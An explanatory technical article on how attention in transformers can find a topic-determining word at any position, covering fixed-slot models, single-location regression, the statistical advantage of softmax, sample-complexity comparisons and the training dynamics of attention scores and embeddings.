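# How attention finds the discriminative word at any position, and how to check that it does

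## Discriminative words, fixed slots and attention

Text classification assigns a label, such as a topic, to a piece of text. Often a single word determines the right label. "The goalkeeper arrived late yesterday" is about sport, and so is "Late yesterday the goalkeeper arrived". With "senator" in place of "goalkeeper", both sentences are about politics. The other four words stay the same and carry no information about the topic. The deciding word is at position 2 in the first sentence and position 4 in the second, so a model that labels both correctly must respond to it in either place.

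Attention, the central operation of the transformer (the type of neural network behind current large language models), lets a model find the discriminative word at any position. It computes a weighted average over the words of the input, and the weights can depend on the words themselves, regardless of their positions. But if the discriminative word is nearly always in the same position in the training data, the model may learn the position instead and fail when the word moves.

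A *discriminative word* is a word whose identity determines the correct output, and a *filler word* carries no information about it. In *On the Dynamics of Training Attention Models*, Lu, Mao and Nayak (2021) generated sentences that each contained exactly one discriminative word, which they called a "topic word", and filler words drawn at random from a separate dictionary. Their synthetic dataset had four topics with two topic words each, and each sentence contained 20 fillers drawn from a dictionary of 5,000. Words in real text don't divide so cleanly, so for SST2, a dataset of sentences labelled positive or negative, they used a graded measure called "topic purity". A word's topic purity is the difference between the shares of positive and negative sentences among all training sentences that contain it. A word that occurs only in positive sentences has purity 1, a word that splits 90 to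 10 has purity 0.8, and a word that occurs equally often in both has purity 0.

Some words are discriminative only in combination with others. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and a second version ending in "wide". The last word determines whether "it" refers to the chicken or the road, but only because the rest of the sentence mentions both. "Goalkeeper", by contrast, is discriminative by itself. Much of the exact theory concerns this easier case. For example, *Attention Layers Provably Solve Single-Location Regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which one token at a varying position determines the output.

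### Tokens, embeddings and fixed slots

A neural network works on vectors, so software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which can be whole words or parts of words. MIT's *Transformers*, a chapter of course notes, gives the example of "talked", which may become "talk" and "ed". Each token has a row in a table, and that row is its *embedding*, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The embedding doesn't depend on position, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, so "goalkeeper" has the same one at position 2 as at position 4. A real tokenizer might split "goalkeeper" in two or treat "Late" and "late" as different tokens, but the arithmetic is easier if every word is one token and capitalization is ignored.

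A simple way to use five embeddings is to join them end to end and multiply the resulting vector by a weight matrix. A *fixed-slot model* is any network that, like this one, has separate weights for each input position. Course slides from UMass Amherst describe a language model of this type that predicts the next word after "the students opened their". The embedding of each of the four input words is multiplied by different rows of the weight matrix. Teaching material from Aalto University illustrates the same design with rock-paper-scissors. Each past move takes three input nodes, one per option, so a network that receives two moves has 6 inputs and a network that receives ten has 30.

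The separate weights have a use: they preserve order, so that rock followed by paper differs from paper followed by rock. The cost appears when the discriminative word moves. Take the simplest fixed-slot model, which computes a number for "sport" as

$$\text{sport} = w_1 \cdot x_1 + w_2 \cdot x_2 + w_3 \cdot x_3 + w_4 \cdot x_4 + w_5 \cdot x_5,$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of the word at position $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight vector for that position. Suppose every training sentence about sport has "goalkeeper" at position 2. Training then shapes $w_2$ so that its product with the embedding of "goalkeeper" is large. In "Late yesterday the goalkeeper arrived" the same embedding meets $w_4$, which training has adjusted only for words such as "late". Nothing that the model learned about "goalkeeper" in slot 2 carries over to slot 4. It could learn the word again in every slot, given enough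 examples for each, but the amount to learn then grows with the length of the sentence.

### How attention computes its result

Attention applies the same learned weight matrices, $W^K$ and $W^V$, to every token, whatever its position. From each embedding $x_j$, the network computes a *key* vector $k_j = x_j W^K$ and a *value* vector $v_j = x_j W^V$. It matches the keys against another vector, the *query* $q$. The values hold the content that goes into the result.

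The source of the query depends on the model. Lu and colleagues use one query for all sentences. In a transformer, every token has its own query, $q_i = x_i W^Q$, and a classifier often reads the result at a special marker token placed at the start of every sentence. The marker has the same embedding in every sentence, so its query in the first layer is also the same, which makes the two designs equivalent there. Marion and colleagues use this correspondence to connect their simplified model with a transformer layer, and they note that it holds only for a single layer.

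The computation then has three steps. The *attention score* of token $j$ is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d_k$:

$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

The softmax function turns the scores into *attention weights*, which are positive and sum to one:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}.$$

The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

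$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j.$$

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. They write all this for many queries at once as $\text{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices. They divide by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because the dot products spread out as the vectors get longer. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. The model used vectors of length 64, which gives a standard deviation of 8. Without the division, two fillers whose dot products differ by 8 would get weights that differ by a factor of $e^8$, or about 3,000, before the model has learned anything. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the softmax then has extremely small gradients, which would slow learning. With the division, a typical difference is around 1.

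Now suppose "goalkeeper" has a score of 2 and each of the four fillers a score of 0. (With 64-dimensional vectors, a score of 2 comes from a raw dot product of 16.) The exponentials are $e^2 \approx 7.39$ for "goalkeeper" and $e^0 = 1$ for each filler, which sum to 11.39 over the five words.

| Word | Position in the first sentence | Position in the second sentence | Score | Exponential | Weight |
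|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| goalkeeper | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.65 |
| arrived | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| late | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| yesterday | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |

Let each word's value be a single number: +1 for "goalkeeper", −1 for "senator" and 0 for the fillers. If "senator" also scores 2, the output is 0.65 for the sport sentences and −0.65 for the political ones, so a classifier can tell them apart by sign alone.

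A plain average of the five values would also have the right sign, at 0.2 and −0.2, wherever the discriminative word appears. Attention improves on it by giving that word more weight than the fillers. Lu and colleagues start their model near the plain average, with all scores close to zero. In their sentences of 21 words, the topic word then has a weight of about 0.05, and the values of the 20 fillers, which in practice are not exactly zero, can easily outweigh its value. The softmax counters this when the topic word's score rises. With $m$ fillers at score 0, a discriminative word with score $s$ gets the weight $e^s/(e^s + m)$. Among 20 fillers, a score of 2 gives a weight of only 0.27, but a score of 3.6 restores the 0.65. The score needed to keep a given weight grows only with the logarithm of the number of fillers.

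*Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks (2026)*, a mathematical monograph, credits the first mechanism of this kind to Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Earlier translation networks compressed the whole source sentence into one vector of fixed length. Bahdanau and colleagues kept one vector per source word and computed a new weighted sum of these vectors for each word of the translation. A small neural network, rather than a dot product, calculated the weights. Among models trained on English–French sentence pairs of up to 50 words, theirs reached a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) of 26.75, against 17.82 for the model without attention. When it translated "European Economic Area" into French, where the noun comes first, it aligned "zone" with "Area", skipping "European" and "Economic". This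 example comes from real text and involves a word out of its usual order, but it is weaker evidence that the match depended on the word's identity. The source vectors came from a recurrent network, which processes words in sequence, so they also contained information about neighbouring words and their order.

### Why word order drops out, and what brings it back

In the formula for $c$, the index $j$ only labels the terms of a sum. Rearranging the words reorders the terms in this sum and in the softmax denominator, but changes neither total. "The goalkeeper arrived late yesterday" and "Late yesterday the goalkeeper arrived" therefore give exactly the same pooled vector, as do the other 118 orderings of the five words.

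This holds for one fixed query. When every token has its own query, the layer returns one vector per token, and a new word order returns the same vectors in the new order. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland (2024)* uses the standard terms, calling the output for a given token permutation *invariant* and the layer as a whole permutation *equivariant*. Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, extends the argument to any number of layers. If the first layer returns the same vectors in a new order, the second layer's input is also only reordered, and so on through the stack. A transformer without any signal of position therefore cannot solve a task in which reordering changes the answer. "The goalkeeper blamed the senator" and "The senator blamed the goalkeeper" contain the same words, so such a model cannot determine who blamed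 whom.

Cirrincione notes that tasks that depend only on which words occur do not, by definition, need a position signal. The goalkeeper sentences are such a task. A model that ignores word order suits it, and could not learn to rely on position even if the discriminative word always appeared in the same position in the training data.

Language models need to account for order because most of what they process depends on it. A *positional encoding* gives the network each token's position, either through a vector added to the embedding or, in schemes such as rotary encodings, through a change to the attention score. A *causal mask* sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights become zero and each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it.

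A causal mask makes a transformer sensitive to word order even without positional encoding. Cirrincione states the theorem for any transformer without a positional signal, but the proof requires every token to attend to every other. *Transformer Dissection (2019)* proves that attention with a causal mask is not permutation equivariant. In the goalkeeper sentences, "goalkeeper" at position 2 can draw only on "the" and itself. At position 4 it can also draw on "late" and "yesterday", so its vector after the first layer is different. A marker at the end of the sentence can draw on all five words, so it would still get the same pooled result from the first layer, but from the second layer on its inputs differ. Models that generate text from left to right have such a mask. They also have many layers (from 12 to 96 or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin), each with several *attention heads*,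 units that compute their own sets of weights. Indifference to word order is therefore an exact property of the attention formula, but not of a large language model as a whole.

The architecture allows a single attention head to find the discriminative word at any position if the keys of "goalkeeper" and "senator" match the query and the keys of the fillers do not. Training may not produce such keys, because a network that receives position information can also reduce its errors by giving a high score to the position where the discriminative word usually appears.

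A correct answer on familiar sentences does not show whether an attention head finds a word by its content or by its position, but an observer can test this by moving the word. Suppose one head gives a score of 2 to "goalkeeper" wherever it appears (*content-based attention*), and another gives a score of 2 to whatever word is at position 2 (*positional attention*). On "The goalkeeper arrived late yesterday", both heads put a weight of 0.65 on "goalkeeper", so their displayed weights look the same. On "Late yesterday the goalkeeper arrived", the content-based head still puts 0.65 on "goalkeeper", while the positional head puts 0.65 on "yesterday" and only 0.09 on "goalkeeper". A model whose answer depends on the positional head has learned a *positional shortcut*, a rule that uses a token's position instead of its content and fails when the word moves.

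## Why fixed input slots fail where attention succeeds

A fixed-slot model has to learn each word separately in every slot, so it can't avoid tying what it learns to position. An attention head can avoid this, though it may still learn a positional shortcut.

Each of Lu and colleagues' synthetic sentences has 21 words, including a topic word drawn from a list of 8. If the topic word can appear anywhere, a fixed-slot model needs examples of all 8 × 21 = 168 combinations of word and position, while a model that applies the same weights at every position only has to learn 8 words. In 1,000 training sentences with the topic words spread evenly, each combination occurs about 6 times and each word 125 times. The fixed-slot model must also learn to ignore the filler words at every position, which makes 105,000 combinations for a dictionary of 5,000 words.

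Uneven data makes this worse. If the topic word only appears in the first ten positions during training, the 88 combinations involving the other 11 slots have no examples. The count is too pessimistic because it treats words as unrelated. Similar words have similar embeddings, so a slot that has learned "goalkeeper" may also respond correctly to "striker", but this doesn't help the other slots.

Researchers knew about the problem long before transformers. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, discussed networks that represent time by position in the input. The first event of a sequence goes into the first element of the input vector, the second into the second, and the network processes the whole vector at once. Such a network needs a buffer to collect the input and some rule for when to read it. It also has a rigid length limit, because the input layer must have room for the longest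 possible pattern. Elman also objected that a pattern and its shifted copy are quite different vectors. For example, (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0) contain the same pattern three steps apart, but no element is active in both, so their dot product is zero. A network can learn to treat them alike, but only if the training data requires it.

Plaut, McClelland and colleagues (1996) called the same difficulty the *dispersion problem* in their work on neural networks that convert a word's spelling into its pronunciation. With separate input units for each letter position, the letter L activates different units in "log", "glad" and "split", so the network has to learn its sound three times. Plaut and colleagues reduced the problem by sorting letters into those before the vowel, the vowel itself and those after it, which puts all three Ls in the first group. This works for one-syllable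 words because they share that structure. Sentences have no comparable structure, so nobody can assign the discriminative word a slot in advance.

### Averaging removes the slots but dilutes the signal

The simplest model without slots is a plain average of the words' values, which gives each word in a 21-word sentence a weight of 1/21. Suppose the discriminative word has the value 1 and the values of the 20 filler words vary independently around 0 with standard deviation σ. The average then contains a signal of 1/21 and noise of σ√20/21, so the noise matches the signal when σ reaches about 0.22. In a text of 1,000 words, the noise matches the signal when σ is only about 0.03.

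If attention gives the discriminative word a score of $s$ and each filler a score of 0, the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor of $e^s$, or about 37 when $s = 3.6$.

Training can also reduce the noise directly by pushing the fillers' values towards zero. Averaging then works well, and may be all a classifier needs for a task like the goalkeeper sentences. Averaging stops working when the other words have values of the same kind as the discriminative word's.

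Marion and colleagues constructed an example of this from two-sentence texts. The label is positive or negative and depends only on the sentiment adjective in the second sentence. One text following their pattern is "The city is dirty. Her black cat is very nice." A second pattern swaps the colour and the sentiment adjective, as in "The city is dirty. Her nice cat is very black." Both texts are positive. Replacing "nice" with "nasty" flips the label, while replacing "dirty" doesn't affect it. An average over the words gives "dirty" as much weight as "nice", and training can't set the value of "dirty" to zero because the word determines the label whenever it appears in the second sentence.

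### Single-location regression

Single-location regression is a mathematical version of this situation. The input is a sequence of $L$ tokens $X_1, \dots, X_L$, each a vector of $d$ numbers. One token, at a hidden position $J_0$ that varies from input to input, determines the output $Y$, which is a number:

$$Y = X_{J_0}^\top v^\star + \xi.$$

Here $\xi$ is random noise with variance $\varepsilon^2$ that no model can predict, and $v^\star$ is a direction (a vector of length 1) that reads the answer off the informative token. A second direction, $k^\star$, marks which token that is:

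$$X_{J_0} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\sqrt{d/2}\;k^\star,\ \gamma^2 I_d\right), \qquad X_\ell \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d)\ \text{ for } \ell \neq J_0.$$

All tokens are random. The fillers are centered at zero, and the informative token is centered at a point $\sqrt{d/2}$ from zero in the direction $k^\star$. The model has to learn both directions, which Marion and colleagues assume are at right angles. This is nearly true of any two random directions when $d$ is large.

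In one of their experiments, $d$ is 400 and $\gamma^2$ is 1/2. The informative token's component along $k^\star$ is then about 14, give or take 0.7, while a filler's is about 0, give or take 1. Anyone who knows $k^\star$ can pick out the informative token almost without error. Vector length doesn't help distinguish them, since both kinds of token have an average squared length of 400. Every filler also has a component along $v^\star$, which can be read as an answer but is irrelevant.

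In the sentiment example, $v^\star$ separates positive from negative adjectives, and "dirty" and "nice" both have a component along it. The direction $k^\star$ has to capture both that a word expresses sentiment and that it is in the second sentence. Marion and colleagues add a positional encoding to the embedding, simplified to distinguish only the two parts of the text. So even in this example, the model finds the deciding word partly by its position.

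### Why every linear predictor fails

A linear predictor multiplies each token by a weight vector for its slot and adds the results, like the simplest fixed-slot model. Marion and colleagues calculated the best one exactly. If the informative token is at position $j$ with probability $p_j$, the best weight vector for slot $j$ is $b_j v^\star$, with

$$b_j = \frac{\gamma^2 p_j}{1 + p_j(\gamma^2 - 1)}.$$

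The marker direction $k^\star$ doesn't appear in the solution. To use it, the predictor would have to multiply each token's reading along $v^\star$ by an indicator of whether that token carries the mark, but a linear formula can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. The predictor therefore relies on how often each slot holds the informative token.

When all positions are equally likely, the mean squared error (above the unavoidable $\varepsilon^2$) is

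$$\gamma^2 - \frac{\gamma^4}{\gamma^2 + L - 1}.$$

With $\gamma^2 = 1/2$, a model that always answers zero has an error of 0.5. The best linear predictor has an error of 0.474 for 10 tokens and 0.488 for 21, and its advantage over answering zero disappears as the sequence gets longer. Standard methods for finding a few relevant inputs among many, such as the Lasso, don't help because they select the same slots for every sequence.

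The linear predictor is optimal if the informative token always stands in the same place. The cases between a fixed and a random position matter for positional shortcuts. Suppose the token is at position 1 in 90% of sequences of 10 tokens and is spread evenly over the other nine positions in the rest. The formula then gives an average error of 0.13, well below 0.5. But the error is only about 0.02 when the token is in its usual place and about 1.16 when it isn't. The second figure is more than twice the error of always answering zero, because the predictor still bases its answer mostly on position 1, which now holds a filler.

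This result covers only linear predictors. A fixed-slot network with several layers can compute products, so it could in principle solve the task. Marion and colleagues note that its number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length, which may make training very slow, whereas the size of an attention layer doesn't depend on length. They also describe an exception, a network that applies the same small nonlinear function to every token and sums the results. It could solve the task without attention, though it looks unlike the networks used in practice. The linear predictor therefore fails because it gives each position its own weights and only adds the results.

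### From a perfect selector to an attention layer

If $k^\star$ and $v^\star$ were known, it would be natural to compute $X_\ell^\top k^\star$ for every token, pick the token with the largest result, and take its inner product with $v^\star$. Marion and colleagues turn this oracle into a predictor that a network can learn.

Picking the largest value (the argmax) is an all-or-nothing operation. A small change in $k$ usually leaves the choice as it was, so gradient descent, which improves parameters by following the slope of the error, has no slope to follow. Replacing the argmax with a softmax solves this:

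$$T(X) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \text{softmax}(\lambda X k)_\ell \; X_\ell^\top v.$$

The vectors $k$ and $v$ are now learned parameters, and $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the highest score. This is an attention layer with one fixed query, where $\lambda X_\ell^\top k$ are the attention scores and $X_\ell^\top v$ are the values.

The softmax is hard to analyse because each weight depends on all the tokens. For their proofs, Marion and colleagues therefore replaced it with the error function erf, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that acts on each token separately:

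$$T_\lambda(X) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \text{erf}(\lambda X_\ell^\top k)\; X_\ell^\top v.$$

With $d = 400$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and the true directions, the informative token gets a weight of about 0.95, and the fillers get weights of either sign, typically around 0.1 in magnitude. For 10 tokens, Marion and colleagues' error formula gives about 0.11, compared with 0.474 for the best linear predictor. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the nine fillers and is due to using erf, since a softmax with $\lambda = 1$ would leave the fillers only about a hundred-thousandth of the total weight.

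Marion and colleagues proved that, as vectors get longer, the error of the erf predictor with the true directions approaches the lowest possible value, $\varepsilon^2$, when $L$ is much smaller than $1/\lambda^2$ and $1/\lambda^2$ is much smaller than $d$. The informative token's input to erf is of order $\lambda\sqrt{d}$, which becomes large, so its weight approaches 1. Each filler contributes a random amount of order $\lambda$. These amounts partly cancel, so the sum of $L$ of them is of order $\lambda\sqrt{L}$, which goes to zero. The predictor needs the bend in the erf curve to treat large scores differently from small ones.

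### Whether training finds the two directions

Marion and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges to the true directions, up to a change of sign in both, which leaves the predictor the same. The proof assumes that gradient descent works on the exact expected error, as if data were unlimited, and that $\lambda$ stays constant. It also assumes that training starts with $k$ perpendicular to $v^\star$, $v$ perpendicular to $k^\star$, and $k$ and $v$ perpendicular to each other. Choosing a start that meets these conditions exactly requires already knowing $k^\star$ and $v^\star$. Random directions in high dimensions come close to meeting them, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

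In their simulations from random starting points, the outcome depended on $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ decreased slowly during training, the model recovered both directions in 30 repetitions. With a constant $\lambda$ of 0.9, it found $v^\star$ almost perfectly, but the alignment of $k$ with $k^\star$ stalled at about 0.3, where 1 is perfect. With a constant $\lambda$ of 0.1, some runs succeeded completely and others learned neither direction. When $\lambda$ decreased, $v$ aligned much faster than $k$, so the model learned to read the answer long before it learned where to attend.

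Marion and colleagues also trained a full transformer layer, with a softmax, a separate query matrix and a feedforward part, on the task, using sequences of 10 tokens with 80 dimensions each. In 20 repetitions it solved the task, and its weights aligned with $k^\star$ and $v^\star$. The product of its query and key matrices was almost exactly of rank one, so the layer scored tokens along a single direction, as the simplified model does. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the simplification, at least for one layer.

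They acknowledge three limits of the task: the length is fixed, the tokens are independent of each other, and the output depends on a single token. Real sentences meet none of these conditions. They tried relaxing the last one with a variant in which two tokens determine the output and the model has two attention heads. The error became low, but each head aligned only partly with the directions it should have learned, so a low error didn't mean that each head had specialized in one of the tokens.

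To link their work to real language models, Marion and colleagues returned to the two-sentence texts and tested BERT, a transformer with 12 layers and 110 million parameters, without further training. At every layer, they fitted a linear classifier to predict the label from the vector of the marker token at the start of the text. Before the first layer, this vector is the same for every text, so accuracy was 50%. Averaged over the 12 layers, accuracy was 100% on the 15,552 training texts and 95% on new texts with the same patterns and adjectives. Since only attention can move information from other tokens to the marker, it must have carried the information about the label.

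The 95% accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems that the classifier can find the deciding adjective in new positions, because the test texts used the same two sentence patterns as the training set. When Marion and colleagues changed the sentence pattern, the adjectives or both, accuracy fell to between 64% and 75%. The two test sets with a new pattern were small, at 144 and 96 texts. Some of what the classifier had learned carried over to the changed texts, but much of it depended on familiar words and structures.

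### What the softmax adds

*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) compares softmax with other ways of computing the attention weights. In its version of the task, the length can vary, and a parameter $\nu$ sets how clearly the informative token stands out. In one variant, the informative token's component along $k^\star$ is on average $\sqrt{\nu}$ standard deviations above that of a filler. The answer has variance 1, so always answering zero gives an error of 1.

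At $\nu = 0$ nothing distinguishes the informative token, and for a fixed length the best predictor is a plain average of the readings along $v^\star$. Its error is $1 - 1/L$, or 0.95 for 21 tokens, so averaging removes only about 5% of the error when every filler has its own reading along $v^\star$.

At higher values of $\nu$, Duranthon and colleagues proved that softmax attention with the right parameters has the lowest error of any predictor. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a token is the informative one, given all the tokens, is proportional to the exponential of its score. Normalizing these exponentials gives the softmax, so each attention weight equals that token's probability. The best prediction is the average of the readings weighted by these probabilities. Softmax matches the probabilities because the task generates data in which a token's odds of being informative grow exponentially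 with its score. Other data could favour another function.

*Linear attention* uses $1 + \text{score}$ as the weight, without an exponential and without normalization. Theorists often study it because it is easier to analyse. For sequences of fixed length, Duranthon and colleagues found that its lowest error is

$$1 - \frac{L + \nu(L-1)}{L^2 + \nu(L-1)}.$$

The analysis covers only solutions in which the learned key and value directions don't mix, and simulations support this restriction. With 21 tokens and $\nu = 100$, the informative token is 10 standard deviations above the fillers, yet linear attention still has an error of 0.17. Its error falls only in proportion to $1/\nu$, while softmax attention's error falls exponentially. The gap is wider in a variant where the token with the largest component along $k^\star$ always determines the answer, however small its lead. There, softmax attention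 can reach zero error at any sequence length, while linear attention's error approaches that of always answering zero as the sequence grows.

Normalization and the exponential both contribute to the softmax's advantage. Normalization adapts the weights to the length of the input. If sequences of one, two and three tokens are equally common and nothing marks the informative token, the error is 0.39 with the softmax and 0.5 with linear attention, because linear attention can't give tokens larger weights in shorter sequences. The exponential makes high scores dominate. Duranthon and colleagues also tested normalized softplus, which grows only linearly at high scores. It handled varying lengths, but performed increasingly worse than the softmax as sequences got longer, because the small weights on many filler tokens add up.

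These comparisons assume unlimited data. With limited data, softmax attention no longer had the lowest possible error, but it still did better than linear attention in every setting Duranthon and colleagues tried. They analyzed this case with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but simulations agreed closely with its predictions.

Some evidence suggests that the advantage extends to actual language models. Duranthon and colleagues reproduce results from Shen and colleagues (2024), who trained models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters with softmax attention and with alternatives that need less computation. All the models did about equally well on tests of general language ability, but the softmax models were consistently better at retrieving one fact hidden in a long, unrelated text. This fits the theory, but the models differ in more than the weighting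 function, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

### How much data each kind of network needs

A deep fixed-slot network might still succeed where linear predictors fail. Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025) addressed this possibility in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* by asking how many training examples different networks need, regardless of network size. In their task, each of the $N$ input tokens comes with a list of $q$ positions, and the correct output at that token depends only on the tokens at those positions. In a simple version, all tokens have the same list, so the whole input has a single answer.

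A *feedforward network* here is any network with a fixed-slot first layer, whatever its later layers do. Consider the simple version with a list of one position $t$, where the answer is $u^\top x_t$ for some unknown direction $u$ of length 1. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues proved that after $n$ training examples, the network's error in the worst case over $u$ is at least

$$1 - \frac{n}{Nd},$$

where always answering zero would give 1. For 1,000 tokens of 10 numbers each, the network needs at least 10,000 examples to bring the error to zero, and after 5,000 the error is still at least 0.5.

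The proof makes the slot-counting argument precise. Training with the usual penalty on large weights makes the first layer's weights combinations of the training inputs. With $n$ examples, these cover at most $n$ of the $Nd$ directions in which an input can vary, and the network doesn't respond to variation in any other direction. The task has only $d$ unknown numbers, the entries of $u$, because the same $u$ applies at every position, but the feedforward network has to learn them separately at each of the $N$ positions. Making the first layer infinitely wide doesn't help, and neither does giving the network the relevant position, whatever the format. The result requires training to end either at a solution with this penalty or at the solution with the smallest weights.

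| Network | Examples needed, one answer for the whole input | Examples needed, separate answer at each token |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | At least $Nd$ | At least $Nd$ |
| Recurrent | Almost independent of $N$ | At least a power of $N$ |
| Transformer, one layer | Almost independent of $N$ | Almost independent of $N$ |

"Almost independent" means that the number of examples needed grows only with powers of the logarithm of $N$. The result for transformers requires at least $q$ attention heads. With fewer heads, a transformer can't learn some versions of the task from any amount of data. Finding a single discriminative word takes only one head. The guarantee applies to the transformer that best fits the training data within a limit on the size of its weights, and Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues didn't prove that gradient descent finds it. When they trained all three kinds of network, the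 number of examples needed followed the same pattern.

Recurrent networks do well in the simple version because they process one token at a time with the same weights, so they have no fixed slots either. They struggle when the output at each token depends on a different part of the input, because their internal state must then hold nearly all of the input and grow roughly in proportion to $N$. Classifying a sentence by one discriminative word resembles the simple version because it requires a single answer. For this kind of task, the results show that attention needs less data than a network with fixed slots, but they don't show that it needs less than a recurrent network.

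Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*, compared network sizes instead of amounts of data. Their task gives the model $T$ tokens of $d$ numbers each and a query that names $q$ positions, and the model must output the average of the tokens at those positions. They proved that gradient descent on the expected error trains a one-layer transformer to solve the task with a width of order $d + q \log T$. A fully connected (feedforward) network can't solve it exactly unless its first layer has at least $Td$ neurons. In their experiment, with 200 tokens of 5 numbers and 3 named positions, the transformer used vectors of length 175, while the bound for the fully connected network is 1,000 neurons.

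The word "cannot" in that paper's title is stronger than the theorem. The theorem shows that a model whose first layer is too narrow has an error of at least $(T-q)/(Tq(T-1))$, which is about 0.0017 with the experiment's numbers. A model that always answers zero has an error of about 1.67, a thousand times as much. The bound therefore rules out a perfect solution but not a good approximation. The lower bound from Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues is more informative here, since it shows that the error stays large until the number of examples approaches $Nd$.

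### When the input says where to look

In the tasks of Mousavi-Hosseini and Wang, unlike in the goalkeeper sentences, the input specifies which positions matter, as if each sentence came with the note "the topic word is word 4". The transformer has to follow the note, which it can do without recognizing any word by its content.

Wang and colleagues confirmed this by training a smaller transformer and inspecting its attention matrix. The part that compares positional encodings was close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which matches each named position with itself. All other entries had gone to zero, so the attention scores depended only on positions. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues constructed a solution of the same form for their proof, and the weights of their trained transformer matched it. Unlike a positional shortcut, such a head still works when the relevant token moves, because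 the note changes with it, but it could not find "goalkeeper" in a sentence without a note.

Single-location regression is closer to that problem, since the model has to learn the marker direction $k^\star$ and recognize the informative token from its vector. A fixed-slot network would have to find the token as well as read it, which probably takes at least as many examples as reading a token whose position it already knows. But the bound of $Nd$ doesn't cover this case, and Marion and colleagues left it to future work to study rigorously how well such networks learn single-location regression.

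## How training leads attention to the discriminative word

In single-location regression, the model learned to read the answer long before it learned where to attend. Lu and colleagues explained this kind of learning at the level of individual words. For their topic sentences, they derived a formula that links a topic word's attention score to the length of its embedding, and showed that growth in either speeds up growth in the other.

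### One topic word among fillers

Each sentence contains one topic word and $m$ fillers. The model receives the words without their order, as a *bag of words*. Each word $w$ has the score $s_w = q \cdot k_w$, and its embedding $v_w$ also serves as its value. Unlike in a transformer, training adjusts each word's key and embedding separately. The shared query $q$ stays fixed, which doesn't limit the model because suitable keys can produce any set of scores from any nonzero query. The attention layer passes the weighted average $c = \sum_w \alpha_w v_w$ to a classifier, which assigns a probability to each topic.

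Training starts with scores near zero and very short embeddings. For each training sentence, let $g$ be the direction in which $c$ would have to move to reduce the classifier's error fastest. Gradient descent then changes the embedding and the score of a topic word $t$ at the rates

$$\frac{dv_t}{dt} = \eta f_t \,\langle \alpha_t\, g \rangle, \qquad \frac{ds_t}{dt} = \eta f_t \,\langle \alpha_t\, (v_t - c) \cdot g \rangle.$$

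Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $f_t$ is the share of training sentences that contain the word, and the angle brackets stand for an average over those sentences. (Lu and colleagues multiply each embedding by the length of the query, which keeps the query out of the equations.)

In the first equation, the embedding moves in the direction that helps the classifier, and it moves faster when the word has more attention weight. In the second, the score rises when the word's embedding extends further along $g$ than the sentence average, so a word gains attention if it helps the classifier more than the words around it do. A longer embedding in the right direction therefore raises the score, a higher score raises the weight, and a higher weight makes both the embedding and the score change faster. Lu and colleagues call this mutual promotion.

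The fillers' scores and embeddings follow the same equations but hardly change. With 800 training sentences and eight topic words, each topic word appears in about 100 sentences. Each filler appears in only about three, and these may have different topics, so their effects partly cancel. Lu and colleagues therefore treat the fillers' scores and embeddings as constant. In their experiments, the fillers' scores stayed within about 0.02 of zero.

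### The link between score and embedding length

If the fillers have scores of 0 and embeddings close to zero, the sentence average is just $c = \alpha_t v_t$. The difference $v_t - c$ is then $(1 - \alpha_t)\,v_t$, and $1 - \alpha_t$ equals $m/(e^{s_t} + m)$. Putting this into the second equation and using the first to replace the terms with $g$ gives

$$\left(1 + \frac{e^{s_t}}{m}\right)\frac{ds_t}{dt} = v_t \cdot \frac{dv_t}{dt}.$$

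The classifier, the learning rate and the word's frequency have all dropped out, because they affect both rates in the same way. The right-hand side is the rate of change of $\lVert v_t \rVert^2/2$. Adding up the changes from a start at zero gives the identity

$$\lVert v_t \rVert = \sqrt{2\left(s_t + \frac{e^{s_t}}{m} - \frac{1}{m}\right)}.$$

For 20 fillers, it gives the following values. The last column is the attention weight times the embedding length, which is the size of the word's contribution to the average.

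| Score | Embedding length | Attention weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 (1/21) | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.73 | 2.67 |

Between scores of 1 and 3, the embedding nearly doubles in length, but the word's contribution grows eightfold. When the embedding length is near zero, the score is roughly half its square, so a length of 0.1 gives a score of only about 0.005. The model therefore has to learn something about what the word predicts before its attention changes noticeably.

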